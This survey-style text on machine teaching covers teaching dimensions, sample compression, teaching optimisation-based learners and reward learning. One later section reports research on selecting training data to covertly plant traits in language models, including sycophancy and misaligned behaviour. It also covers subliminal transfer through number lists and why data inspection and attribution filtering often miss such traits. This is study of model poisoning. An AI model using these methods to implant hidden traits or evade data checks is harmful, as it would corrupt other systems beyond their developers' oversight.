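In all three rows of the earlier table, the RTD is no larger than the VC dimension, d. Doliwa and colleagues proved that this holds for every class with a VC dimension of one, and for every class in which the overlap of two concepts is itself a concept, as with rectangles and conjunctions (if the class includes the concept that labels everything negative). For classes of the second kind, the teacher starts with the largest concepts and shows a set of positive points, none of them superfluous, such that any concept containing them all contains the whole target. The class shatters every such set, so the teacher needs at most d points. They also proved that RTD and VC dimension are equal for *maximum* classes, which have as many concepts as their VC dimension allows.

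The RTD can also be larger than d. Manfred Warmuth found the smallest class for which this happens, which can be pictured as five lamps in a ring. Two neighbouring lamps are always lit, and the lamp opposite them may or may not be, which makes ten possibilities. For any two lamps, both are lit in two of the ten possibilities, both are dark in two, only the first is lit in three, and only the second is lit in three. All four patterns therefore occur on every pair of lamps, so the VC dimension is at least two. It isn't three, because three lamps in a row are never all lit and any other three are never all dark. But two examples always leave at least two possibilities, so even the concept that goes first needs three examples, and the RTD is three.

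Doliwa and colleagues proved that any class with an RTD above its VC dimension has at least ten concepts and five points. Combining n separate rings gives a VC dimension of 2n and an RTD of 3n, so the gap can grow without limit while the ratio of RTD to VC dimension stays at 3/2. Chen, Cheng and Tang later found classes with a ratio of 5/3 using SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical constraints. But Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, report that a large class drawn at random almost certainly has an RTD below its VC dimension.

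### From an exponential bound to a quadratic one

Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether the RTD is always at most some constant times d. Nobody has settled this, but the known upper bounds have improved a great deal. Their proofs show that every class of VC dimension d contains at least one concept with a small teaching set. This bounds the RTD because removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, so we can remove that concept and repeat the argument on the rest of the class.

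One can find such a concept by choosing k labeled points that are consistent with as few concepts as possible, but at least one. If k is large enough, the remaining concepts produce fewer patterns of labels on small sets of points than the original class did, because otherwise a different choice of k labeled points would have left even fewer concepts. Repeating this step on the remaining concepts eventually leaves a single concept, and all the points chosen along the way form its teaching set.

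How large k must be depends on how many patterns are missing at the start. A VC dimension of d guarantees only that any d + 1 points are missing at least one of the 2^(d+1) possible patterns. With only that guarantee, the first step needs on the order of d × 2ᵈ points. In 2015 Moran and colleagues gave a bound of this exponential size that also grew very slowly with the number of concepts. A year later Chen, Cheng and Tang removed that dependence.

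Hu and colleagues start from larger sets, of about 4.7d points, on which a far greater share of the patterns must be missing. A class with a VC dimension of 10, for example, can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the possible patterns on 48 points. With so many patterns missing, the step from x + 1 points to x points costs a number of examples roughly proportional to x. Adding these costs up over all the steps gives a total proportional to d². With the constants worked out, the result is

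RTD(C) ≤ 39.3752 d² − 3.6330 d.

The formula improves on earlier bounds because it grows more slowly as the VC dimension increases, but it is far from exact when the VC dimension is small. For a VC dimension of 2, it gives an upper bound of 150 examples, although Chen and colleagues had already shown that six are enough, and the hardest class that Hu and colleagues knew of needs three.

Getting a bound proportional to d in the same way would require each step to use a fixed number of examples, which Hu and colleagues describe as the bottleneck of their approach. In 2025 Compton and colleagues proved limits on the greedy version of the construction, which in every round adds the k labeled points that narrow the class the most. If k = 1, the teaching set can grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts, which is no better than halving the class each time. If k = 2, it can still grow with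 the logarithm of that logarithm, and similar lower bounds hold until k reaches some fixed fraction of d. A proof of the conjecture along these lines would therefore have to consider many points at once.

### How hard the numbers are to compute

To check whether a class has an RTD of at most k, one can repeatedly look for k labeled points that agree with exactly one remaining concept and remove that concept. If no such points exist while concepts remain, the RTD is larger than k. Removing a concept never makes the others harder to teach, so the order of removal doesn't affect the result. This method is fast for a fixed k, but its running time grows steeply with k, which can be as large as the logarithm of the number of concepts. In that case, the running time for a class of size n is about n to the power log n. Manurangsi showed that no method can be substantially faster, under an assumption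 somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

Computing the NCTD is harder still. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-hard. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching based Parameters*, describe several models of teaching as matching problems, in which every concept must get its own set of at most k labeled examples under conditions that depend on the model. In recursive teaching, the teacher can assign these sets one at a time, but in non-clashing teaching no order is guaranteed to work, because choosing a set for one concept can rule out the only good set for another.

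### Is NCTD ever larger than the VC dimension?

Nobody has found a class whose NCTD is larger than its VC dimension. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that Warmuth's ring of five lamps has an NCTD of two, which is no larger than its VC dimension. If only two neighbours are lit, the teacher can show both. If the opposite lamp is also lit, the teacher can show that lamp and the first of the two neighbours, going clockwise. Since NCTD ≤ RTD, the quadratic bound of Hu and colleagues also applies to the NCTD, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked whether the NCTD is always at most the VC dimension d.

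*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, a preprint from the spring of 2026, does not settle the question because its second lemma is false. Its method repeatedly finds a set of d labeled points that agrees with exactly one remaining concept, assigns the set to that concept, and removes the concept. The second lemma asserts that such a set always exists, on the grounds that the VC dimension would otherwise be at least d + 1. Warmuth's class is a counterexample. Its VC dimension is two, but every pair of labeled points agrees with at least two of the ten concepts, so the method fails in the first round.

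A general argument also shows the problem. The method is the same as the test for whether the RTD is at most d, so if it always succeeded, no class could have an RTD above its VC dimension, but Doliwa and colleagues proved that some classes do. The preprint illustrates the method on a class of ten concepts and four points, where it happens to work. The inequality itself may still be true despite the error, and Warmuth's class satisfies it.

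In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026), Khazaliya and Kuske still describe the question as open and do not cite the preprint. They settle it for one kind of class, which is built from a planar graph. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and it is planar if it can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. Each concept in the class is the closed neighbourhood of a point, meaning that point and all the points joined to it. Earlier in 2026, Bhore and colleagues showed that five examples are enough for the closed neighbourhoods of any planar graph. Khazaliya and Kuske reduced this to two, which is the best possible bound. If the teacher may use only positive examples, the bound falls from seven to four, which is also the best possible.

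The proof that two examples are enough removes a few concepts at a time. Suppose some point u has at most four neighbours. Then at most five concepts contain u, namely those centred on u or on one of its neighbours. The teacher uses u as a positive example for each of them, which separates them from all other concepts. One more example per concept is enough to prevent clashes among them, because every class of at most five concepts has an NCTD of at most one. The teacher then sets these concepts aside and continues with the rest of the graph. If every point has at least five neighbours, the proof uses a separate argument to find a suitable group of six. It is still NP-hard to decide whether a given collection of such neighbourhoods needs one example per concept or two.

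Other researchers have proved the inequality for *balls* in trees and some other graphs, where a ball contains all points within a given number of steps of a centre. In 2025, Ganian and colleagues added results on teaching balls from positive examples only. Results for particular kinds of graph don't settle the general question. Proving the inequality for all graphs is no easier than the original problem, because, as Khazaliya and Kuske note, any finite class can be represented by closed neighbourhoods in some graph without changing its NCTD.

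### Sample compression

In November 2026, researchers made a large advance on a related problem called *sample compression*, which Littlestone and Warmuth posed in 1986. One person has a large set of labeled points that agree with some concept in a class, and keeps only a few of them. From these few, another person must reconstruct a rule that correctly labels every point in the original set. For rectangles, four points are enough: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples. The smallest rectangle that contains these four also contains all the other positive examples and none of the negative ones.

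Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a class is learnable from random examples if a fixed number of kept points is enough for samples of any size. It is harder to determine how this number depends on the VC dimension, d. The conjecture is that on the order of d points are enough. Moran and Yehudayoff's 2016 bound for general classes is exponential in d. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved that on the order of d² log² d examples are enough, along with a string of about d log² d bits.

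Cogentic, an AI system of cooperating agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without any hints about how to approach the conjecture. Its first bound was roughly d to the sixteenth power, which it improved in several steps, at a total cost of about $344. The researchers, including Warmuth, then simplified the proof.

Cai and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on the exponential bound for general classes. But Mansouri and Zilles had already announced a slightly smaller scheme, built from recursive teaching, in their December 2022 preprint *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic in the VC Dimension*. Cai and colleagues do not cite that preprint. They do point out an obstacle to using recursive teaching for compression, since its teaching sets can include points from anywhere in the domain, and these may be missing from the sample.

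In the new scheme, both people first agree on an order of all the concepts, which can be any order. Most of the kept points only divide the class into groups whose members label all these points alike. The concept that comes first in the order represents its group. The remaining kept points, with their labels, determine how much weight each representative gets, and a weighted majority vote of the representatives gives the right label for every point in the sample. Choosing the first concept in a fixed order resembles preference-based teaching, but there the order has to suit the class.

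Compression can be much harder than teaching, because whoever compresses a sample can't add new points to it. In the class of 1,024 concepts that Goldman and Kearns built, a teacher needs only one example, the concept's own point. But a sample may contain only the ten points whose labels give the concept's number in binary. Those points can be labeled in all 1,024 ways, and a single kept example with no extra bits can't distinguish them.

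Compression can also need fewer examples than teaching, because it has no rule against codes. With five independent lamps, non-clashing teaching takes three examples, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a compression scheme that keeps only two. Two labeled lamps out of five can form 40 messages, enough for all 32 combinations. A teacher and learner who used this scheme would always succeed, but they would break the Goldman–Mathias rule.

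## Teaching learners that fit a model by optimisation, all at once or step by step

The learners so far have worked by ruling out hypotheses. Most machine learning programs instead choose the single model that minimises some measure of error, and a teacher who knows how they choose it can teach some targets exactly that a consistent learner could not learn from finitely many examples. On the continuous line, for example, no finite set of true examples rules out every threshold except 0.3. But a *support vector machine*, a standard method for sorting items into two groups, puts the boundary in the middle of the gap between the groups. If the teacher gives it 0.2 labelled white and 0.4 labelled black, the boundary falls at exactly 0.3. Liu and Zhu therefore define the teaching dimension separately for each learning algorithm.

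### The teacher's problem contains the learner's

Let D be the data, and let A(D) be the model that the learner arrives at by training on D. In the general form that Zhu and colleagues give, the teacher chooses D to minimise

TeachingRisk(A(D)) + η × TeachingCost(D).

The teaching risk measures how far the learner's model is from what the teacher wants, for example by the squared distance between its parameters and the target's. The teaching cost is often just the number of examples, but it can also be higher for examples that are harder for a student to absorb. The weight η sets how much a unit of cost counts relative to a unit of risk. If η is 0.01 and each example adds 1 to the teaching cost, an extra example is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01.

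The teacher can also fix a budget and minimise the risk, or fix the largest acceptable risk and minimise the cost. This last version gives the classical teaching dimension when A(D) is the version space, the cost is the number of examples, and the risk is zero if only the target is left and infinite otherwise.

The problem has two levels because training is usually an optimisation problem too:

A(D) = the θ that minimises the sum of loss(x, y, θ) over all examples (x, y) in D, plus λ‖θ‖².

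The loss measures how badly the parameters θ fit an example with input x and label y. The last term, the *regulariser*, penalises large parameters, and λ determines how strongly. Ordinary training data contain noise and accidental patterns, and the regulariser keeps the learner from fitting these too closely. A teacher's examples contain neither, but the regulariser still limits how closely the learner fits them. The best teaching data have to compensate for this, so they can look quite different from typical data.

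### Aiming past the target

*Ridge regression* shows this with a single number. The learner wants to find the slope θ of a line y = θx, and minimises the squared errors plus λθ². After one example, its answer is

θ = xy / (x² + λ).

Suppose the true slope is 2 and λ = 1. The point x = 1, y = 2 lies on the true line, but the learner concludes that the slope is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. For the learner to conclude that the slope is 2, the teacher has to show the label 4 at x = 1, because 4/(1 + 1) = 2. In general, if the target slope is θ\*, the label has to exceed the true value θ\*x by λθ\*/x.

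| Example | Slope learned if λ = 0 | Slope learned if λ = 1 | Slope learned if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 (true) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x = 1, y = 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 1, y = 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| x = 10, y = 20 (true) | 2 | 1.98 | 1.94 |

Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who can choose any input but must label it correctly, from a lying teacher, who can attach any label. They remark that lying may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher can bring this learner as close to the target as desired, but never exactly to it. One way is to choose a large x, as in the last row of the table. If x can't exceed 1, the teacher can repeat the true example, but bringing the slope to 1.99 takes 199 copies.

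In other respects the regulariser makes teaching easier. With two features and target weights (3, 4), Liu and Zhu's recipe gives the single example x = (3, 4) with the label 26 instead of the true 25, again for λ = 1. Without a regulariser, infinitely many pairs of weights would fit this example, and the learner would need a second one. With the regulariser, the learner has only one best pair, which points in the same direction as x, so one example is enough however many features there are.

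A false label breaks the first part of the Goldman–Mathias rule, which requires every example to be true of the target. Liu and Zhu write that ridge regression breaks the second part too, because more true examples will generally change the learner's model. This is wrong for ridge regression, because a learner already at the target has no error on a true example, so the example doesn't change its model. For instance, a learner that has seen the label 4 at x = 1 has slope 2, and if it then sees the true label 2 there, its slope is still (4 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The claim does hold for logistic regression, where even correctly labeled examples keep changing the weights.

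A Bayesian learner, which starts from a prior belief and updates it, calls for the same kind of exaggeration. Suppose the learner believes that a type of parcel weighs 10 kg on average, with a variance of 1 on that belief, and knows that individual parcels vary around the average with a variance of 4. The true average is 12 kg. The teacher needs only one parcel, but it has to weigh 20 kg, because the learner counts its prior guess four times as much as the parcel, and (4 × 10 + 20)/5 = 12. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) gives the formula for the overshoot, which is the distance between the true mean and the learner's prior guess, multiplied by the ratio of the parcel variance to the belief variance.

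### How many examples linear learners need

Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for ridge regression and two classification methods, the support vector machine and *logistic regression*. Both classifiers multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and label an item +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Some versions also add a constant, the offset, which the regulariser does not penalise. In the table, ‖θ\*‖² is the sum of the squared target weights (excluding the offset), ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the regulariser is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

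| What the learner should acquire | Ridge regression | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no offset | 1 | ⌈λ‖θ\*‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖θ\*‖² / 0.2785⌉ |
| Exact weights and offset | 2 | 2⌈λ‖θ\*‖² / 2⌉, possibly one fewer | 2⌈λ‖θ\*‖² / 0.557⌉, possibly one fewer |
| Boundary only, no offset | – | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary only, with offset | – | 2 | 2 |

For example, if the target weights are (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, λ‖θ\*‖² is 2.5. Without an offset, a support vector machine then needs three examples and logistic regression needs nine.

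The difference comes from how much a single example can counter the regulariser, which pulls the weights towards zero. The learner stops where the examples balance this pull. For it to stop at the target, the examples' contributions, measured along the direction of the target weights, must add up to λ‖θ\*‖². In a support vector machine, an example contributes its margin up to a limit of 1, and contributes nothing once the margin exceeds 1. In logistic regression, an example with margin m contributes m/(1 + eᵐ), which is never more than about 0.2785. In ridge regression, a single example can contribute the whole amount, because the teacher can make the label as large as necessary.

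The teaching sets don't look like random samples. For the support vector machine with weights (3, 4), the teacher can show the point (0.1, 0.133) three times, each time with the correct label, +1.

Often the learner only has to classify correctly, so its exact weights don't matter. Weights of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) produce the same boundary if there is no offset, so the teacher can aim for weights so small that the regulariser has little effect on them. One example is then enough, or two with an offset. The two examples can be placed as mirror images across the boundary. This works for any number of features. With 1,000 features, the VC dimension of these boundaries is 1,001, but the teaching dimension is still two.

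### One example at a time

Many learners never see the whole training set at once. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the learner adjusts its weights a little after each example, in the direction that reduces its loss on that example fastest. If w is its current weights, g the gradient of the loss and α the learning rate, its new weights are w − αg. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a teacher who knows w and uses it to pick the next example. The teacher aims to get the learner to the target weights w\* as quickly as possible, rather than to find the smallest training set.

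The teacher's rule follows from multiplying out the squared distance to the target after one step:

‖w − αg − w\*‖² = ‖w − w\*‖² + α²‖g‖² − 2α⟨w − w\*, g⟩.

The first term on the right is the current distance, which the teacher can't change. The second depends on the size of the update. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the *difficulty* of the example, since learners make large updates on examples they get badly wrong. The inner product in the third term measures how well the update points at the target, and they call it the example's *usefulness*. The teacher picks the example with the lowest value of α² × difficulty − 2α × usefulness.

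Suppose the learner has weights (0, 0), the target is (2, 0), the learning rate is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error. The squared distance to the target is 4. All labels below are true.

| Example | Difficulty | Usefulness | Squared distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 0), y = 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| x = (1, 1), y = 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| x = (2, 0), y = 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| x = (0, 1), y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

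The third example is the most useful, but it moves the learner from 0 to 4, overshooting the target by as much as the learner had fallen short. The second moves the learner partly sideways rather than directly towards the target. The last teaches nothing because the learner already gets it right.

The size of the update matters most early, when errors are large, so the teacher starts with easy examples. As the learner nears the target, an example's usefulness matters more, so the teacher moves to harder ones. Liu and colleagues saw this order when their teacher chose images of handwritten digits for a simple classifier. The classifier also progressed faster than one given the same images in random order.

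If the teacher can make up any example, the best direction for x is straight along the remaining error, x = γ(w − w\*) for some number γ. The update then also lies along this line. If ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the learner's prediction, the new error is

(1 − αγℓ′) × (w − w\*).

Teaching is exponentially fast if, whatever the learner's current parameters, the teacher can find a γ and a label that keep γℓ′ above some fixed positive number and at most 1/α. Each step then moves the learner towards the target without overshooting and removes at least a fixed share of the error, so the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε), as in active learning. If γℓ′ equals 1/α exactly, one step is enough.

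For linear regression with true labels, γℓ′ is the squared length of x. In the example above, the first input has length 1 and halves the error. An input of (√2, 0) would eliminate it. Exponential teaching can still be slow. If the learning rate is 0.01 and no input can be longer than 1, each example removes at most 1% of the error, so reducing it a thousandfold takes at least 688 examples.

A teacher following this rule plans only one step ahead, so it doesn't always find the best sequence. Trying every sequence is impractical, since 100 available examples and ten steps give 100¹⁰ sequences. Liu and colleagues prove that the rule never does worse than random examples if, of any two learners, the one closer to the target is always still closer after each takes its best next step. With squared loss, this condition holds if the teacher can use any input vector up to a certain length.

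### When the teacher does not know the learner

The label 4 produces a slope of 2 only in a learner with λ = 1. If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is sure to teach the slope exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher *probe* the learner by asking it for a prediction. Suppose the teacher shows the label 4 at x = 1, and the learner predicts 2.5 for x = 1. Since 4/(1 + λ) = 2.5, λ must be 0.6. The teacher can then correct the slope with a second example at x = 1, labelled 1.2, because (4 + 1.2)/(2 + 0.6) = 2. If the learner's predictions are noisy, the teacher can only estimate λ, and may have to alternate between teaching and probing.

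Liu and colleagues give two methods for a step-by-step teacher who can see the learner's predictions but not its weights. The first estimates an example's usefulness as the learner's loss on it minus the target's loss. For the usual loss functions, this estimate is never higher than the true usefulness. The second trains a copy to imitate the learner's predictions and chooses examples for the copy. In their experiments, both methods mostly beat random examples, but the first did poorly with support vector machines. A teacher who knows nothing about the learning algorithm can only try out data sets and see how well the learner does.

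### One set for many learners

A lecturer has to give every learner the same examples. Zhu, Liu and Lopes point out that no finite set of examples can teach the exact slope to two ridge learners with different values of λ. The learner with the larger λ always gets a smaller slope, so at most one of them can learn the exact slope.

They therefore ask for the smallest set that leaves every learner within an allowed error, e. If λ ranges from λ₁ to λ₂ and no input is larger than 1, the number of examples is

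(λ₂ − λ₁)|θ\*| / 2e − (λ₁ + λ₂)/2,

rounded up, and at least one. (If the slope is so close to zero that the untaught learners are already within e, they need none.) For a slope of 2, an allowed error of 0.1 and values of λ from 0.5 to 1.5, this gives nine examples. The teacher shows x = 1 nine times with a label of about 2.22. The learner with the weakest regulariser ends up at 2.1, the one with the strongest at 1.9, and everyone else in between. If λ goes up to 2.5, the number rises to 19. An honest teacher would need 29 examples even for the narrower range.

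The number of examples needed depends on how widely the learners' values of λ are spread, so a thousand learners need no more examples than two at the ends of the same range. The teacher can also divide the class into groups and give each group a different lesson. For values of λ from 0.5 to 1.5, six groups with one example each are enough, which reduces the total from nine examples to six. Teaching each learner separately would take one example per learner, so grouping uses fewer examples when the class has seven or more learners.

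### Choosing from data that already exist

A teacher who can't make up examples may still be able to choose them from an existing collection. In the step-by-step setting, this works well if the collection's examples point in enough different directions that one always lies roughly along the remaining error.

Instead of giving false labels, the teacher can also choose a biased sample of genuine measurements. Suppose many people have measured y at x = 1, where the true value is 2, and their results scatter around it. The ridge learner with λ = 1 would need infinitely many typical measurements to reach a slope of 2. But if the teacher picks four measurements that average 2.5, the slope is 10/(4 + 1) = 2.

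Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, do something similar with language models. They start from an ordinary collection of preference data, in which each item consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They then pick a behaviour, described by an instruction such as "You really love owls", and score each item by how much the instruction changes a model's preference between the two answers. If r⁺ is the preferred answer, r⁻ the rejected one, p the prompt and s the instruction, the score is

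[log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)].

Suppose the model assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction, and 2.2 times the probability with it. The score is then log 1.1, or about 0.1. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep only the items with the highest scores and train another model on them, without the instruction. The second model behaves as though it had received the instruction. In one experiment it answered in Spanish, although the training data contained no Spanish.

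Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain why this might work. To a good approximation, each training example can be represented as a list of about 10,000 numbers, and each instruction as a direction in the same space. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all point slightly towards or away from the owl direction. Suppose a teacher selects 10,000 examples of length 1, each with a component of 0.05 in that direction and the rest random. The shared components add up to 500, while the random parts mostly cancel and come to only about 100, so the sum points mostly in the owl direction even though no single example reveals the effect.

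The selection also works on models from different families than the one that scored the examples, perhaps because different models represent examples in similar ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms this transfer for more harmful traits. Researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to encourage either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or misaligned behaviour. Every model they trained showed more of the chosen trait than it had before, and more than after training on a random selection.

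### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs without anyone having to select examples that teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A language model is told to love owls and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a second copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names the owl far more often than it did before this training.

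Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the first step of training. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher has since moved a small distance, for example by learning a trait. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't point away from the teacher's change.

In a small example, a model with two weights, a and b, answers one question with a and another with a + b. The teacher and the student each start with a and b at 0. The teacher learns to answer 1 to the first question by raising a to 1, which also changes its answer to the second question to 1. The student trains only on the teacher's answer to the second question. Gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally until they sum to 1, so each ends at 0.5. The student's answer to the first question has moved halfway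 to the teacher's, although the student never trained on that question.

In the general case, let Δ be the teacher's change in weights and J the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that minimises half the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the inner product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So under the step-by-step rule, with the teacher's weights as the target, every example has a usefulness of zero or more. This holds whatever the inputs contain, and the usefulness is positive whenever JΔ isn't zero, so even a slight first-order effect on the teacher's outputs is enough.

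The proof depends on the shared start. Suppose a student in the two-weight example starts with a = 0 and b = 3. Its answer to the second question is 3, and gradient descent brings this down to 1 by lowering both weights by 1. This makes a = −1, which moves the student away from the teacher's answer to the first question.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a small teacher network and a small student network through their whole training. Each had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise. It recognised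 55% of the digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of the steps, but they were almost perpendicular to that direction, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from every update, the student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In this network, at least, the small component that the theorem predicts persists and accounts for the student's improvement on digits.

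A teacher's trait doesn't always show up in the outputs that the student copies. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the teacher could recognise digits and clothes, but had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. Students copied only its outputs for digits. Small convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, picked up almost none of the confusion, while a narrow network of a simpler type picked up about 40% of it.

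Later experiments show that transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student come from the same model, but that this isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on numbers generated by teachers biased towards a particular animal, and control models on numbers from unbiased teachers. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of these students gained far more, up to 61 points.

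Tang and colleagues replaced all the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn to match how often the teacher began a list with each number. This kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. So part of the signal for the trait can lie in how often the teacher uses each number, even though no reader would connect those numbers with an animal.

### Which learners pick up the trait

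The effect also depends on how the student trains. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the strongest transfer at medium ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain stochastic gradient descent.

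Feng and colleagues traced the peak at medium ranks to using one learning rate for all ranks. With the best rate for each, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But the effect is not an artifact of LoRA, because full training also passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 lists. Plain gradient descent worked too, given enough different examples, and Tang and colleagues found the same in a smaller model.

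Low ranks and explicit penalties on the weights both strengthened the transfer here, but in ridge regression the regulariser weakens the teacher's influence, and the teacher has to exaggerate to compensate. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a general liking for cats is a simple change that explains all the lists at once, whereas a student with more freedom can memorise them one by one. This may not hold for more complex traits.

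Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows a trait can depend on the instruction it is given. Their students trained with a standard opening instruction that gave the model's name. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when that instruction was present, but in only 13% without it, hardly more than the 9% before training, so a test without the training instruction could easily miss the trait.

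Inspecting the data is no more reliable. In the ridge example, someone who saw only the point x = 1, y = 4 would guess a slope of 4, and would need to know λ to work out that the learner will choose 2. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a language model. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests methods that estimate which training examples are responsible for a trait, so that developers can remove them. Removing as few as 10% of the examples sometimes undid much of the effect, but not consistently across models and animals. Removing individual tokens, the small units of text that models process, worked better when the researchers chose tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. But finding these tokens requires access to such teachers, and someone checking a data set for an unknown trait wouldn't know which preferences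 to compare.

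## Teaching a reward function by demonstration

A teacher can teach a reward function by demonstrating behaviour, such as walking to a destination. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning assumes each walk follows the best route, so the teacher chooses walks that rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible.

### How an action becomes an inequality

As before, the reward of a state s is a weighted sum of features, here whether the ground is gravel or mud:

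R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The robot can see the features φ but doesn't know the weights w. For any course of action, it can add up how much of each feature the person would collect, with later steps counting for less. These totals are the *discounted feature counts*, μ. With a discount factor of 0.9, three gravel steps in a row give a gravel count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the count is an average over the possible outcomes. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the total discounted reward is w · μ.

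Now suppose the person takes action a in state s, although action b was also possible. If a is optimal, then

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) counts what the person collects by taking a and then following their usual policy, and μ(s, b) counts what they would collect by taking b once and then returning to that policy. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through zero. A single action gives one inequality for each alternative, so a step on a grid with four directions gives three.

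The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that, for linear rewards, the class consists of exactly those weights under which, in every state, following the policy gives at least as high an expected return as taking any other action once and then following the policy. Checking single deviations is enough because a policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal.

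### Gravel and mud

Suppose each step on gravel carries a penalty of 1, each step on mud carries a penalty of 4, and there is no discounting. The robot doesn't know these penalties, so let g be the penalty for gravel and m the penalty for mud (the weights are then −g and −m). At each of several forks, the person can either cross a single step of mud or go round it on gravel.

| What the person does | What the robot can conclude |
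|---|---|
| takes 3 gravel steps instead of 1 mud step | m ≥ 3g |
| takes 1 mud step instead of 5 gravel steps | m ≤ 5g |
| takes 2 gravel steps instead of 1 mud step | m ≥ 2g |

The first two demonstrations show that the penalty for mud, m, is between three and five times the penalty for gravel, g. They also rule out a negative g, because no negative g satisfies 3g ≤ m ≤ 5g. The third demonstration then adds nothing. If the person had shown only the second and third, a mud penalty of 2.5 times the gravel penalty would still fit, and a robot using that ratio would walk through the mud where the person takes three gravel steps.

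The two useful demonstrations come from forks where the person is nearly indifferent, with total penalties of 3 against 4 at one fork and 4 against 5 at the other. Choosing one mud step over 20 gravel steps would be just as correct, but it would show only that the penalty for a mud step is at most 20 times that for a gravel step.

If the map has only these three forks, every ratio strictly between 3 and 5 leads to the same choices, so no demonstration can narrow the range further, and none needs to. On another map, it might matter where in that range the ratio falls. At a fork with two mud steps on one side and seven gravel steps on the other, the right choice depends on whether the ratio is above 3.5. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave such questions unanswered.

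The inequalities also don't determine the scale of the costs, because costs of 10 and 40 lead to the same choices as costs of 1 and 4. Even costs of zero satisfy every inequality. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal and so has no practical use. A learner can exclude it by normalising the weights, for instance by requiring their squares to add up to 1. The true costs then become about 0.24 and 0.97.

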